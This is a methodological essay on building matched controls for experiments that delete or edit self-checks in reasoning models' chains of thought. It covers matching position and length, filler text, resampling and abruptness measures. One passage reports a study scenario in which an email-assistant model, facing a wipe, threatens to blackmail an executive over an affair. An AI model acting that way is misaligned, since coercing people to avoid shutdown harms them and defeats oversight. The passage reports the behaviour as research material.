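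Regenerating the continuation avoids some of this. But if the trace stated an answer before the check, that answer is still in the context, so the control edit should also come after it.

### Matched cuts in ROM

Wang and colleagues used position controls for a different purpose, to test whether it matters where a model's reasoning is cut off. Their system, ROM, reads the model's internal activations during reasoning and tries to detect when the model has reached a correct solution. It then cuts the reasoning at a nearby sentence or line break and prompts the model for a final answer. They compared these cuts with cuts chosen without regard to the reasoning's content.

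The fixed control cut every trace at the same fraction of its length. This fraction was the share of all reasoning tokens that ROM kept for that model and benchmark, counting traces ROM never cut as kept in full. The random control cut each trace at a point drawn separately from a range centred on the same fraction. If ROM kept 40 per cent, for example, the cut could fall anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent of the way through the trace. Both controls moved the cut to a sentence or line break in the same way, and used the same answer prompt and grading.

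Across two models and three benchmarks, ROM was 6.7 to 16.0 percentage points more accurate than the fixed cuts and 9.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the random ones. Adding the answer prompt to the full reasoning changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.4 points, so the prompt alone can't explain the margins.

The fixed control matches ROM in the total amount of reasoning but not in each trace. For example, if an easy and a hard problem have 100 steps each, ROM might keep 20 steps of the first and 80 of the second, while the fixed control keeps 50 of each. The control then cuts 30 more steps from the hard problem than ROM does, and the problem may have needed them. Part of ROM's margin could therefore come from giving hard problems a larger share of the steps, rather than from finding the right sentence within a trace. An experiment on checks can avoid this by matching each check to a control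 in the same trace.

ROM tests where to stop reasoning, not whether a check affects the answer. Each cut removes everything after it, including calculations, checks and restatements. Wang and colleagues come closest to testing a check's effect with a version of ROM retrained to let the model continue through one more attempt, typically a verification, after the first correct solution. Outputs became 36.6 per cent longer and average accuracy rose by 0.25 points. The comparison is still between two stopping rules, and the extra text may not be a check.

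In a separate analysis of the activations, the researchers matched position much more tightly by comparing the 20 tokens just before the end of the first correct solution with the 20 just after it. A classifier given only each token's position and the length of the response was right 50.3 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing (50 per cent), while one given the activations was right 85.9 per cent of the time. The second classifier's accuracy dropped to 48.5 per cent when the researchers moved the boundary to its position in another response.

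### When the nearest step is the wrong control

For a deleted check, however, a neighbouring step is often the worst control, because it is more closely tied to the check than an ordinary step is. In the notebook trace, the step just before the check states the answer being checked, and the step just after repeats it. If the check had found an error, the next step would contain the correction.

Adjacent steps can also have very different effects. On 150 commonsense questions, Garcia corrupted either the last step, which contained the answer, or the step before it. Accuracy was 82 per cent with the full reasoning, 29 per cent with the last step corrupted, and 83 per cent with the step before it corrupted. Nikankin and colleagues found that models' internal signal of a step's importance doesn't track the step's position, so a similar position doesn't imply similar importance.

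Moving the control edit further from the check is difficult because checks cluster late in a trace. Wang and colleagues collected 284 responses with more than one solution attempt, at least one of them correct. The first attempt was correct in 273 of these responses, so every later verification or fresh derivation came after the answer. *TRACES* found a similar pattern on easy problems. The rest of that part of a trace is largely more checks and restatements. A fresh derivation can't serve as a control either, because it recomputes a known result and so counts as a check.

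If an experimenter only accepts an ordinary step from the same side of the answer as a control, they will therefore have to discard many late checks. The remaining sample will over-represent checks made during the working, and the result will mainly apply to those. This may be acceptable, because such checks seem more likely to correct something, but the experimenter should report how many checks had no control and where in the trace they fell. Alternatively, the experimenter can keep the late checks and compare them with restatements, but this answers a different question, the one about inert controls.

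A partial remedy is to avoid editing the ends of the trace. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted random steps from 450 maths solutions to test whether language models acting as judges notice missing reasoning. They deleted only steps between 30 and 90 per cent of the way through each solution, so that a judge could not succeed by looking only at the first or last step. In a solution of median length, 13 steps, this range covers steps 4 to 11.

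The same limits would keep an experiment on checks away from the opening plan and the closing answer line, but they are wide enough to allow a check at 85 per cent to be paired with a control at 35 per cent. In a long trace that first states its answer halfway through, the control would then come before the answer and the check after it. The experimenter can use the middle region to decide which steps are eligible, but still has to match the positions of each pair within it.

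## How can length and style be matched without making the control another check?

A control at the right position can still differ from the check in length and style. The check might have 60 tokens and open with "Wait", while the nearest ordinary step has 12 tokens and opens with "So". Deleting the check then removes five times as much text as deleting the control, along with an obvious change of direction in the reasoning. Choosing a longer control solves the length problem well enough, but choosing one that sounds more like a check creates a new problem, because a step that sounds exactly like a check may actually be checking earlier work.

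### Why length needs matching

Length would matter most if extra text alone made models more accurate. Wang and Reid (2026) tested this in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* by collecting many solutions to each question written by each of 25 models. They paired a shorter solution with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans agreed, with the numbers masked. Without this pairing, longer solutions look worse than they are, because models tend to write more on harder attempts.

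On 500 maths problems, the longer solutions from 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the shorter ones, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.0 to 0. The exception was the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, whose longer solutions were 1.9 points more accurate. When a second language model judged the plans, the differences were −0.7 points for the 13 models and +3.2 points for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. This exception matters because three of the five models that Nikankin and colleagues edited belong to that family.

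Even there, length alone can hardly explain the effect of deleting one step. The longer solutions were at least 50 per cent longer, while one step is about 1 per cent of a 100-step trace. If the 1.9-point difference were proportional to the added length, one step would account for less than 0.04 points.

Wang and Reid also doubt that the gain comes from length. They had a language model label the extra text in each longer solution, without telling it which solutions were correct. Elaboration and restatement were no more common where the longer solution was right and the shorter one wrong than in the reverse case. Verification was more common where the longer solution was right, both in the DeepSeek family and in the independent reasoning models. This fits the idea that checks help, but it is only a correlation, since an attempt that is going well may just give the model more results worth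 confirming.

The better reason to match length is that longer steps contain more content. A 60-token step has room for two calculations and a conclusion, while a 12-token step may hold a single equation. Token count is only a rough measure of content, so it makes sense to also compare how many numbers and arithmetic signs the steps contain. Nikankin and colleagues recorded both, along with each step's similarity to earlier steps and to the problem.

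Their classifier predicted from the model's activations which steps were important, and they then tested whether these features explained its predictions. Each feature, including length and position, correlated only weakly with the predictions. A regression on all the features together did better than chance but much worse than the classifier. A control can therefore match a check on all these features and still matter far more or far less to the answer. Matching on length prevents one systematic difference, and the experimenter needs many randomly drawn controls to average out the others.

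### Deletion, filler and borrowed steps

There are three main ways to keep the length equal, and in each of them the two arms have to receive the same treatment.

| Edit to the check | Edit to the control step | What the arms share | What the edit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Delete a step with the same number of tokens | Length of the edited trace | A gap, at a different point in the argument |
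| Replace it with filler of equal length | Replace the control step with the same filler | Original length, so all later text keeps its place | Text the model would not normally write |
| Replace it with a step from another trace | Replace the control step with the same borrowed step | Original length and ordinary-sounding prose | Facts and numbers from another problem |

An easy mistake with the filler version is to edit the check in both arms, deleting it in one and replacing it with filler in the other. Neither arm then contains the check, so the difference between them measures only the effect of the space it occupied. That can be useful to know, but it can't show whether the check mattered.

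Nikankin and colleagues compared filler with three other edits, changing one step at a time and leaving the rest of the reasoning in place:

- Removal deleted the step.
- Filler replaced it with repetitions of "Let me think...", padded with dots to the original token count.
- Paraphrase had another language model restate the step in different words.
- Context averaging changed the model's activations for the step instead of its text. The researchers placed the step in ten unrelated chains of reasoning, recorded the activations each time and substituted the average. This should remove much of what connects the step to the current problem.

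In the vast majority of cases, none of the four edits meaningfully changed how often the model answered correctly when forced to answer. The researchers attributed this to repetition between steps. They then measured how far each edit shifted the activations of later steps. Where one edit caused a large shift, the others usually did too, although context averaging and paraphrase generally caused smaller shifts than removal or filler. The researchers had hoped to use these patterns to sort steps by function, but the size of the shift did not correspond to the type of step.

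These negative results affect the choice of control. If almost no single edit changes a forced answer, the targeted and control arms will both stay close to the intact rerun, and we will learn little about checks from their agreement. The results also suggest that shortening the trace is not the main source of disturbance, since filler preserved the length but still disturbed the model more than a paraphrase did.

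If single deletions show no effect, an experimenter may remove every check in a trace at once, and small differences in length then add up. If a trace has 12 checks averaging 40 tokens and the 12 controls average 30, the two edited traces differ by 120 tokens, even though each pair looked close. The totals therefore need matching as well as the pairs. Nikankin and colleagues used removal whenever they edited several steps together, because replacement text introduces its own differences and someone has to write it consistently.

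Filler is also never entirely neutral. Wang and Reid tested filler on six models with school maths problems. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote correct solutions at several lengths, and each test model answered after reading one version, cut off before the final step. Padding the shortest version from an average of 19 words to about 119 with fluent text that contained no reasoning changed accuracy by −2.5 to +4.9 points, depending on the model. A version of about 139 words that spelled out the reasoning beat the padded one on every model, by 2.1 to 24.7 points.

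Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the extra words. Wang and Reid describe the filler as matching the token count of their longest version, but that version averaged 285 words, so the 139-word version is the fairer comparison. The filler's own effect, 2 or 3 points in either direction, is as large as the effect of checking in many plausible experiments, so both arms need the same filler.

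The wording of filler also matters, because "Let me think..." resembles the phrases that introduce a check and may lead the model to start one. Garcia's placeholder, which announced a verification, made a model put minus signs on correct answers. A dull sentence about the problem, such as "The shop sells pens and notebooks", is safer, though repeating it to fill 60 tokens produces a very odd passage.

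A step borrowed from another trace reads more naturally but introduces unrelated numbers. Suppose the experimenter replaces step 5 of the notebook trace with "Each crate holds 12 bottles, so 9 crates hold 108 bottles." The model might use the 108 in a forced answer, or generate several sentences about where the crates came from in a regenerated continuation. Using the same borrowed step in both arms does not necessarily equalize its effect, since it may confuse the model more in the middle of a derivation than after the answer.

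Deleting steps of equal length seems the best default, because everything left in the trace is the model's own text. Filler is useful in a second version of the experiment, where it replaces the deleted steps. If removing checks changes more answers than removing controls, and the gap is about the same with filler, a difference in length is unlikely to be the cause.

### Separating the marker from the check

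Style includes sentence length, the amount of arithmetic and the use of questions, but markers, the words or phrases that announce a check, cause the most trouble. Researchers don't agree on which words count as markers. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) uses 13 markers of doubt, including "Wait", "Hmm", "But" and "Let me verify". Nikankin and colleagues also treat "wait" and "verify" as signs of verification, but count "hmm" as filler.

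Markers and checks often occur separately. Nikankin and colleagues print a random sample of steps from the model GPT-OSS-20B. One step reads "But we must check: Did we compute correctly?" but does not carry out the check. Another reads "So ≈ 0.4097 < 1. Good." This step compares a value with a limit but has no marker on either list.

Ignoring markers would also make matching by position less effective. Vitenko compared points at similar depth in 289 correct traces, using a companion model that describes another model's activations in words. The word "answer" appeared in 61.6 per cent of the descriptions taken just before a paragraph that opened with "Wait", and in 22.5 per cent of those taken before a paragraph with no marker. These percentages are rough because the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, but they suggest that a model has usually reached an answer by the time it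 writes "Wait". A control without a marker may therefore come from a point at the same depth where the model has no answer yet.

The marker and the checking content can be varied separately, which gives four kinds of step. In this example, the model has made the mistake described earlier and decided that the customer bought 7 notebooks. The experimenter inserts one of four sentences at the same point and lets the model continue. The invented numbers show how many of 100 such traces end with the right answer, which is 6.

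| | Tests the result | Does not test the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Marker** | "Wait, 7 notebooks cost 35 and 7 pens cost 21, and 35 + 21 = 56, not 54." **70 right** | "Wait, notebooks cost 5 dollars and pens cost 3 dollars, and the customer bought 14 items for 54." **45 right** |
| **No marker** | "7 notebooks cost 35 and 7 pens cost 21, and 35 + 21 = 56, not 54." **60 right** | "Notebooks cost 5 dollars and pens cost 3 dollars, and the customer bought 14 items for 54." **30 right** |

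The marked check and the plain sentence at the bottom right differ by 40 points. Adding the word "Wait" to the plain sentence produces 15 of those points, and testing the result produces the other 25, so an experimenter who compares only the marked check with the plain sentence may wrongly credit all 40 to checking. Without the marker, testing the result adds 30 points. It adds a little less after "Wait", presumably because the word alone already leads the model to look again in some traces.

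If a control edit inserts a bare marker such as "Wait" and the model then regenerates the rest of its reasoning, the marker can prompt a real check in the next sentence, so the control is no longer free of checking. Budget forcing, a technique for lengthening a model's reasoning, works by appending this same word.

Unlike ChainCheck's design, this one has all four cells, so the experimenter can estimate the interaction between marker and test. All four sentences also go in the same place, and their lengths stay within a word or two of each other. The drawback is that the experimenter writes the sentences, and the model might never have produced them itself. In a pilot by Wang and Reid with 335 wordy rewrites, the first token was rejected every time based on the models' own predictions, which gives some idea of how far rewritten text can be from a model's own.

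### "Wait" without a check

To avoid writing text for the model, the experimenter can look in the same trace for steps that open with "Wait" but don't test anything. Steps that open this way should be common. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model's average probability of beginning a paragraph with "Wait" was 15.4 per cent in traces that ended correctly and 25.8 per cent in those that ended wrongly. Because the word is more common in failing traces, a control from a different trace could differ from the check in its chance of success as well as its content.

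Hwang and colleagues divide these steps into two types that look useful for this purpose. They cut each trace at successive points, recorded the probability the model assigned to the correct answer at each one, and found where this probability jumped most sharply. They call a "wait" before the jump "rethink" and one after it "recall".

The names "recall" and "rethink" are misleading for anyone choosing controls. By this definition, a recall wait comes after the model has settled on its answer, and Hwang and colleagues say that these steps "re-check" the decision. They are mostly checks, and probably confirming ones, although "recall" sounds like the model remembering a fact from the problem, which would be harmless. The rethink group includes both attempts to revise the reasoning, such as "Wait, but actually ...", and sentences that extend it, such as "Wait, that's interesting. So ...". Someone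 therefore has to read each sentence and decide what it does before using it as a control.

Suitable controls include a "Wait" that repeats a condition from the problem and one that moves to another method. The repeated condition can act as an inert control. The change of method may alter the rest of the solution, so removing it could change more answers than removing a check does, as Bogdan and colleagues' results for planning and backtracking suggest. Results for the two controls should therefore be reported separately. A "Wait" that drops a result because it is wrong is best left out, since the model has usually just tested that result.

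### A check written for another problem

The experimenter can also keep the form of a check but make its content irrelevant to the problem. In the notebook trace, the replacement might be "Wait, 9 adult tickets cost 72 and 4 child tickets cost 20, and 72 + 20 = 92, not 90." This has the marker, arithmetic and objection of a real check but tests nothing in the trace, so it belongs in the same cell as the bare marker, though it resembles a check much more closely.

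The nearest experiment, in *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), concerns training. A model attempts a problem, is given the result and writes a short reflection on the attempt, usually two to five bullet points. It also makes a new attempt without the reflection. The same model, acting as a teacher with the reflection placed before the problem, scores each token of that new attempt, and training moves the model towards the tokens that the teacher scores higher. The trained model answers without any reflection.

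Liu and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the reflections' content or merely from adding text. They replaced the reflections given to the teacher with ones the model had written about other problems, and accepted a swap only if the two reflections were within 10 per cent of each other in token count. They also shuffled the words, used one fixed template for every problem, and told the teacher only whether the previous attempt had been right. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and on WebShop, a set of simulated shopping tasks.

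| Reflection given to the teacher | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for this problem | 92.4 | 73.3% | 64.7% |
| Written for another problem | 91.8 | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| Written for this problem, words shuffled | 92.4 | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Fixed template | 85.0 | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Outcome of the previous attempt only | 12.3 | 67.2% | 56.8% |
| None | 0 | 65.8% | 54.2% |

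On AIME 2024, matched reflections added 7.5 points to the score without reflection, and mismatched ones added 0.7. Text of the same length and style therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the gain. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 6.8-point gap is about two problems and would be weak evidence by itself. WebShop has far more tasks and shows the same pattern: matched reflections added 10.5 points, and mismatched ones added 1.6.

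The template includes instructions to check, so it isn't purely a control for style. It begins "Carefully verify each computational step" and then recommends checking edge cases. Its 2-point advantage over no reflection could come from encouraging the teacher to check, from the added text or from chance. The printed template also has only 19 words, which is hard to reconcile with an average length of 85 tokens.

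Some of the mismatched reflections were still relevant. When Liu and colleagues had a language model compare 200 pairs, the matched reflections contained relevant information in 78 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of information, and the mismatched ones did in 8 to 15 per cent. Mismatched checks could have the same weakness, because a check like "Let me make sure I haven't dropped a minus sign" is useful in many problems. The experimenter can reduce the overlap by borrowing checks from a different type of problem and by preferring those with specific numbers.

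The design of the control, including the 10 per cent limit on length, carries over to edits of finished traces, but these results don't measure the effect of deleting a check from one. The reflections came before the problem, drew on the known outcome of an earlier attempt, and affected the model through training. An irrelevant reflection can also give a teacher little useful information and leave its behaviour mostly unchanged, whereas ticket prices inserted into a model's own reasoning about notebooks may disrupt that reasoning.

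Nikankin and colleagues tried a related method, context averaging, which changes the model's activations instead of the text. It keeps a step's wording, length and position but replaces its activations with ones formed in unrelated chains. For a check, this would leave "35 + 21 = 56" in place while weakening its link to the notebooks. The method avoids adding unrelated numbers to the text, but it requires access to the model's activations and pairs the text with activations that would not naturally occur with it.

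### The same check without its marker

The third way to deal with the conflict is to leave the check in the trace and edit only its style, for example by changing "Wait, 7 notebooks cost 35 ..." to "7 notebooks cost 35 ...". The control edit is made to the check itself, so position and subject match. If removing the marker "Wait" changes 12 answers in 100 and removing the whole step changes 13, the calculation after the marker contributed very little. If the figures are 2 and 13, the marker can't explain much of the effect.

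Removing only a word or two, such as "Wait", changes the check itself, so it isn't a matched control edit in the sense used so far, which changes another step. It also removes much less text than the targeted edit, which deletes a sentence. The experimenter can replace "Wait" with a neutral opening such as "Here" to avoid shortening the trace, but the targeted edit will still shorten it more. This comparison can therefore supplement a length-matched control but not replace it.

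The rewritten step also needs reading, because some checks lose their meaning without the marker. For example, "Let me verify that n is even" becomes "n is even", which may no longer test anything. Other steps are still checks but become difficult to recognise, especially under a labelling rule as strict as the one in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. A person or model labelling the edited steps should judge whether each one compares a result with something, regardless of how it begins.

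### Why banning "wait" does not remove the checks

Stopping the model from writing markers such as "wait" is much simpler than deleting checks, but it is a poor substitute. NoWait, a method published in 2025, suppresses these words during generation, while softer methods only lower their probability. These methods may well save tokens, and Hwang and colleagues cite a report that removing such words can make reasoning more efficient in some settings.

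A ban on marker words such as "Wait" acts on the top row of the two-by-two table. It blocks checks that begin with a marker, but it also blocks markers used to recall a condition or change the method, and it allows every check without a marker. Because the ban applies throughout the trace, the model's reasoning may take a different path from the first blocked word onwards. If accuracy falls, the experimenter can't tell whether the model missed a check, missed a useful change of direction or did worse because it couldn't use its usual words. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may have kept checking in other words.

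In Vitenko's example, the model kept checking, but in Chinese, when the doubt words were banned. An automatic count of English markers would have recorded fewer checks, although the model was still making them.

Vitenko's own method, VERS, adds a fixed adjustment to the model's activations at paragraph breaks instead of banning words. This pushes the model to continue with the solution rather than express doubt. With VERS, Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, used 45.8 per cent fewer tokens on school maths problems, and its accuracy fell by 0.82 points. On harder problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, it used 31.3 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 3.05 points. On competition problems, models of every size lost between 3 and 7 points.

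Checks may be nearly useless on easy problems and useful on hard ones. In a separate set of 1,000 traces from the same model, the forced answer was already right before 42.6 per cent of the paragraphs with doubt markers, and in 97 per cent of those cases it stayed the same afterwards. But Vitenko counts a paragraph as doubtful only when its first sentence contains one of the 13 English markers, and warns that this misses unmarked checks and checks in other languages. In one example, the steered model still checked its work without a marker. On hard problems at full strength, the small model switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of attempts, and the count can't detect checks written in Chinese.

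A ban also needs its own control. The experimenter could forbid a set of words that are equally common at the start of a paragraph but don't usually announce a check, such as "Now" and "First", and measure how much accuracy changes. Vitenko's steering experiments include a similar control, which applies random adjustments of the same strength at the same paragraph breaks in place of the chosen one. These controls can account for the disturbance that restricting or steering the model causes, but someone still has to read the traces to find out how much checking remains.

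## What if the edited text is unlike the model's own, or the model checks again?

An edit can match its control in position, length and style but still contain text that the model would never have written. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text after the preceding text, and off-policy if it could not. If the experimenter reruns the model from a point in the notebook trace, whatever it writes next is on-policy. A sentence that the experimenter writes, or copies from another model or problem, is usually off-policy, even if it reads well.

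A deletion can leave text that is on-policy, meaning text the model would plausibly write itself, or off-policy, depending on how the experimenter obtains the answer. If the model regenerates everything after the deletion, it continues from its own unaltered text. If the experimenter keeps the later steps and forces an answer, deleting step 5 leaves step 6 referring to a missing total, which the model would be unlikely to write. Filler and checks borrowed from other problems are off-policy in both tests.

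### Two opposite errors

Text unlike the model's own (off-policy text) can make an edit's effect look too large because the model reacts to the oddness itself. The evidence comes from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), which used traces from nine open reasoning models on 600 maths problems that all nine could solve. The researchers edited each trace at five points, dropped the text that followed and sampled eight continuations per edit. In unedited traces, 15.3 per cent of sentences expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. That share rose sharply right after most kinds of edit, then returned to normal within about five sentences.

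Even a correct step written by another model raised it a little. In one example, the model responded to such a step with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and then tested it on the number 23, so a harmless insertion had produced a new check. Most runs still reached the right answer, but recovery could be slow. Inserting a paragraph of unrelated encyclopaedia text lengthened traces by more than 200 per cent on average, and under a token limit some of those runs would end without an answer.

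Paraphrasing had the reverse effect. When another model rewrote the whole trace up to the edit, only 7.6 per cent of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. Von Recum and colleagues think the rewriting removed the hedges and the model continued in the more assertive style. Paraphrasing text as a control may therefore reduce checking even if the experimenter leaves every check unchanged.

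The opposite error occurs when the model ignores or overwrites the edit. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives an example in which someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, and the experimenter edits the model's reasoning to change the 3 to a 7 and the total to 12. The model may continue with 12, object that the problem says 3, or simply write that the total is 8. In the last two cases the answer is still 8, so the edit appears to have no effect.

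A matched control can correct for the disturbance an edit causes, but not for the model checking again. Suppose that losing a check for good would change 10 answers in 100, and that the oddness of the edit changes another 5 in either arm. Leaving chance aside, the targeted edits change 15 answers and the control edits change 5, so the difference is the correct 10. Now suppose the model writes an equivalent check again in 70 per cent of traces, so that only 3 of the 10 changes remain. The targeted edits then change 8 answers and the control edits still change 5, so the difference is 3 instead of 10.

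Models notice some edits much more easily than others. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, told four open reasoning models that someone had altered one step of their reasoning and asked them to find it. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in fewer than 10 per cent. This favours deletion over borrowed text when the rest of the trace stays in place, though a gap might still disrupt a model's reasoning even if the model can't locate it.

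### Handwritten and resampled insertions

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy edits directly. In their main scenario, a model works as an email assistant at an invented company. It reads that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Some runs end with the model threatening to expose him. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models (two Qwen models, a Llama Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1). A related scenario concerned whistleblowing.

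The researchers inserted short sentences that might change the model's course, by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative, for example. They obtained these sentences in four ways:

- Handwritten sentences came from the researchers.
- Cross-model sentences came from another model's traces.
- Same-model sentences came from the model's own traces, but from a different context.
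- Resampled sentences came from running the model again at the insertion point and keeping a sentence with the intended meaning.

They classified the model's immediate response by comparing the 128 characters before the insertion with the 128 after it. "No effect" means the model continued as if the inserted sentence were not there, and "plan shift" means it changed direction. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but did not change direction. An appendix reports the same test on maths problems.

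| Inserted sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | No effect: maths | Plan shift: blackmail | Plan shift: whistleblowing | Plan shift: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Cross-model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same-model | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

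In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as off-policy insertions. They mostly acknowledged the resampled sentences instead, and changed their plans only 3 to 5 percentage points more often. The final decisions differed more. Off-policy insertions mostly left the blackmail rate nearly unchanged, while resampled ones cut it by up to 100 per cent for some targets.

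Same-model sentences did surprisingly badly, given that the model had written them itself, though elsewhere. Fit with the context seems to matter more than vocabulary. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds to the particular plan the model has just proposed, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere. This also makes the result harder to interpret, because resampled sentences may work better only because they are more relevant. Sentences chosen by an agent with access to the model's word probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones.

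In maths, by contrast, the models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often, although resampled sentences scored slightly higher on a separate scale of average effect (3.84 out of 5, against 3.49 to 3.59 for the other types). Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in maths depends less on context. Perhaps an unexpected doubt mid-calculation also makes a model recheck its work, while a doubt it was likely to express anyway changes little. Most studies of verification steps use maths, so researchers can't assume that off-policy text will shrink the effect.

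### What resampling found about checks

Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to measure how much each sentence of a trace matters. They sampled 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second set they kept only the runs in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original. An automatic similarity score decided this, with the cut-off at its median of 0.8. The importance of a sentence is then:

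- Importance = KL(answers when the new sentence differs ‖ answers when the original stays)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and the model is right in 80 per cent of runs with the check and 60 per cent without it. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. If the model were instead right in 95 per cent of runs without the check, the divergence would be about 0.09. The two scores are nearly equal, although the check raises accuracy in the first case and lowers it in the second, so a study of checks also needs to report whether accuracy rose or fell.

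Sentences labelled as self-checking scored lower on this measure than plans and expressions of uncertainty. Late confirmations can't explain the low score, because the researchers left out everything after the point where more than 98 per cent of resamples gave the same answer. The labels may explain some of it. The researchers' uncertainty category includes "Wait, I made a mistake earlier", which is how a check that finds an error often ends, and their example of self-checking ends with "Correct." The self-checking group may therefore consist largely of checks that found nothing wrong.

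The similarity filter also doesn't separate checks from other steps. "Let me add up the cost" and "Let me solve the equation again" differ in meaning, but may both be checks. Bogdan and colleagues found that the model usually replaced an uncertainty sentence with another uncertainty sentence, so many of the comparisons were between two expressions of doubt. They warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten resampled sentences differ from the original.

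### A control from the model's own next steps

An experimenter can adapt this method to checks by sorting the resampled steps by function instead of similarity:

1. Cut the trace just before the check and drop everything after the cut.
2. Have the model write the next step many times at its usual settings.
3. Label each sampled step as a check or a non-check before looking at any answers.
4. Let the model continue from each sampled step to a final answer.
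5. Compare the answers of the two groups within each trace, then average the differences over all traces.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* offers a usable rule for the labels. It counts "Let me double-check the arithmetic here", which begins a check, but not "Let me think again", which tests nothing. Sampling a whole step rather than a single sentence also helps, because a model often announces a check in one sentence and does the calculation in another.

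In an invented example, the notebook trace has reached the wrong answer of 7, and the experimenter samples 200 next steps. Of these, 150 are checks, and 120 of the checks (80 per cent) lead to the right answer. Of the 50 other steps, 25 (50 per cent) do. Writing a check at this point therefore raises accuracy by 30 percentage points compared with whatever else the model would have written.

Every sample in this design starts at the same place in the same trace, so the step number, the difficulty of the problem and any answers already stated are identical. This removes the need for a caliper, a limit on how far apart a check and its control may be. The model's internal state at the cut is also identical, so whether a sample becomes a check depends only on the random draw of words. The model generates all of the text itself, so none of it is off-policy.

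The two groups still differ in more than whether the model checks. When it doesn't check, it may restate the 7 and finish, reread the problem, or try another method. If it finishes, it can no longer find the mistake, whereas rereading may reveal it. Checks are probably also longer and more likely to open with "Wait". The 30-point difference is therefore between checking and whatever the model usually does instead, much as with a random control. The experimenter can split the non-checks by type to see which alternatives account for the difference.

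Non-checks may also be scarce. When a paragraph opened with "Wait", Vitenko's companion model used that word in 43.6 per cent of its descriptions of the activations just before the paragraph, compared with 1.7 per cent when the paragraph had no marker. This suggests that the reasoning model is often already likely to express doubt before it writes the first word. If 97 of 100 samples are checks, the experimenter has to draw thousands more or drop the trace. Dropping such traces limits the result to checks that the model could easily have skipped, which may not be the ones that matter most.

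A late cut can also come after the outcome is mostly settled. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) shows two traces regenerated from 75 per cent of the way through. The correct trace reached the same answer by the same reasoning, while the wrong one followed similar reasoning to a different wrong answer. If most continuations behave like this, checks and non-checks at the same point will lead to much the same results.

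### Measuring how abrupt an edit is

The resampled control works only with regenerated continuations. For forced answers and replacements, the experimenter needs some other evidence that the two edits are equally disruptive. One option is to measure how much each edit surprises the model. The experimenter takes the original text that follows the edited step and has the model calculate the probability of each token, once with the intact trace before it and once with the edited trace:

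- Average negative log-likelihood = −(1/n) × the sum of ln p over the n tokens, where p is the probability of each token given everything before it
- Abruptness = the average after the edit − the average in the intact trace

Von Recum and colleagues observed doubt that faded within about five sentences. That is roughly 150 tokens at the average sentence length in Bogdan and colleagues' traces, so it seems a sensible window. The figures below are invented.

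| Edit | Intact trace | Edited trace | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the check | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Delete the control step | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Replace the check with one about ticket prices | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.70 |

An increase of 0.25 per token makes a 20-token sentence about 150 times less likely (e⁵ ≈ 148). The two deletions are about equally abrupt, so their disruptions plausibly cancel when the two are compared. The replacement is nearly three times as abrupt, so comparing it with a deleted control step would make the check look more important than it is. The calculation requires token probabilities but no new answers, so the experimenter can do it before seeing any results. Nikankin and colleagues' measure of how far an edit shifts the activations of later steps serves a similar purpose but requires access to the model's internals.

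The abruptness measure also picks up some of the effect under study. Without the sum in step 5, "The total is right" is harder to predict, partly because the edit is clumsy and partly because the model no longer has the result of the check. Matching pairs strictly on abruptness would tend to favor controls whose removal affects the later text as much as removing the check does, which could eliminate part of the difference the experimenter wants to measure. It is safer to report the average abruptness for each arm, then see whether the result changes when the most uneven pairs are left out. Macar and colleagues' test with word probabilities also suggests that a low score doesn't show that the text is on-policy.

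### When the check comes back

Regenerating the continuation avoids odd text but lets the model check again. Bogdan and colleagues traced what prompts such checks in one problem, which asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer uses to number the pages of a 488-page book. The sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of five later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points. But the calculation just before it, which gave the difference as 89, had already raised the probability of the same checks by 16 to 28 points, so it could still prompt them if the "Wait" sentence were deleted.

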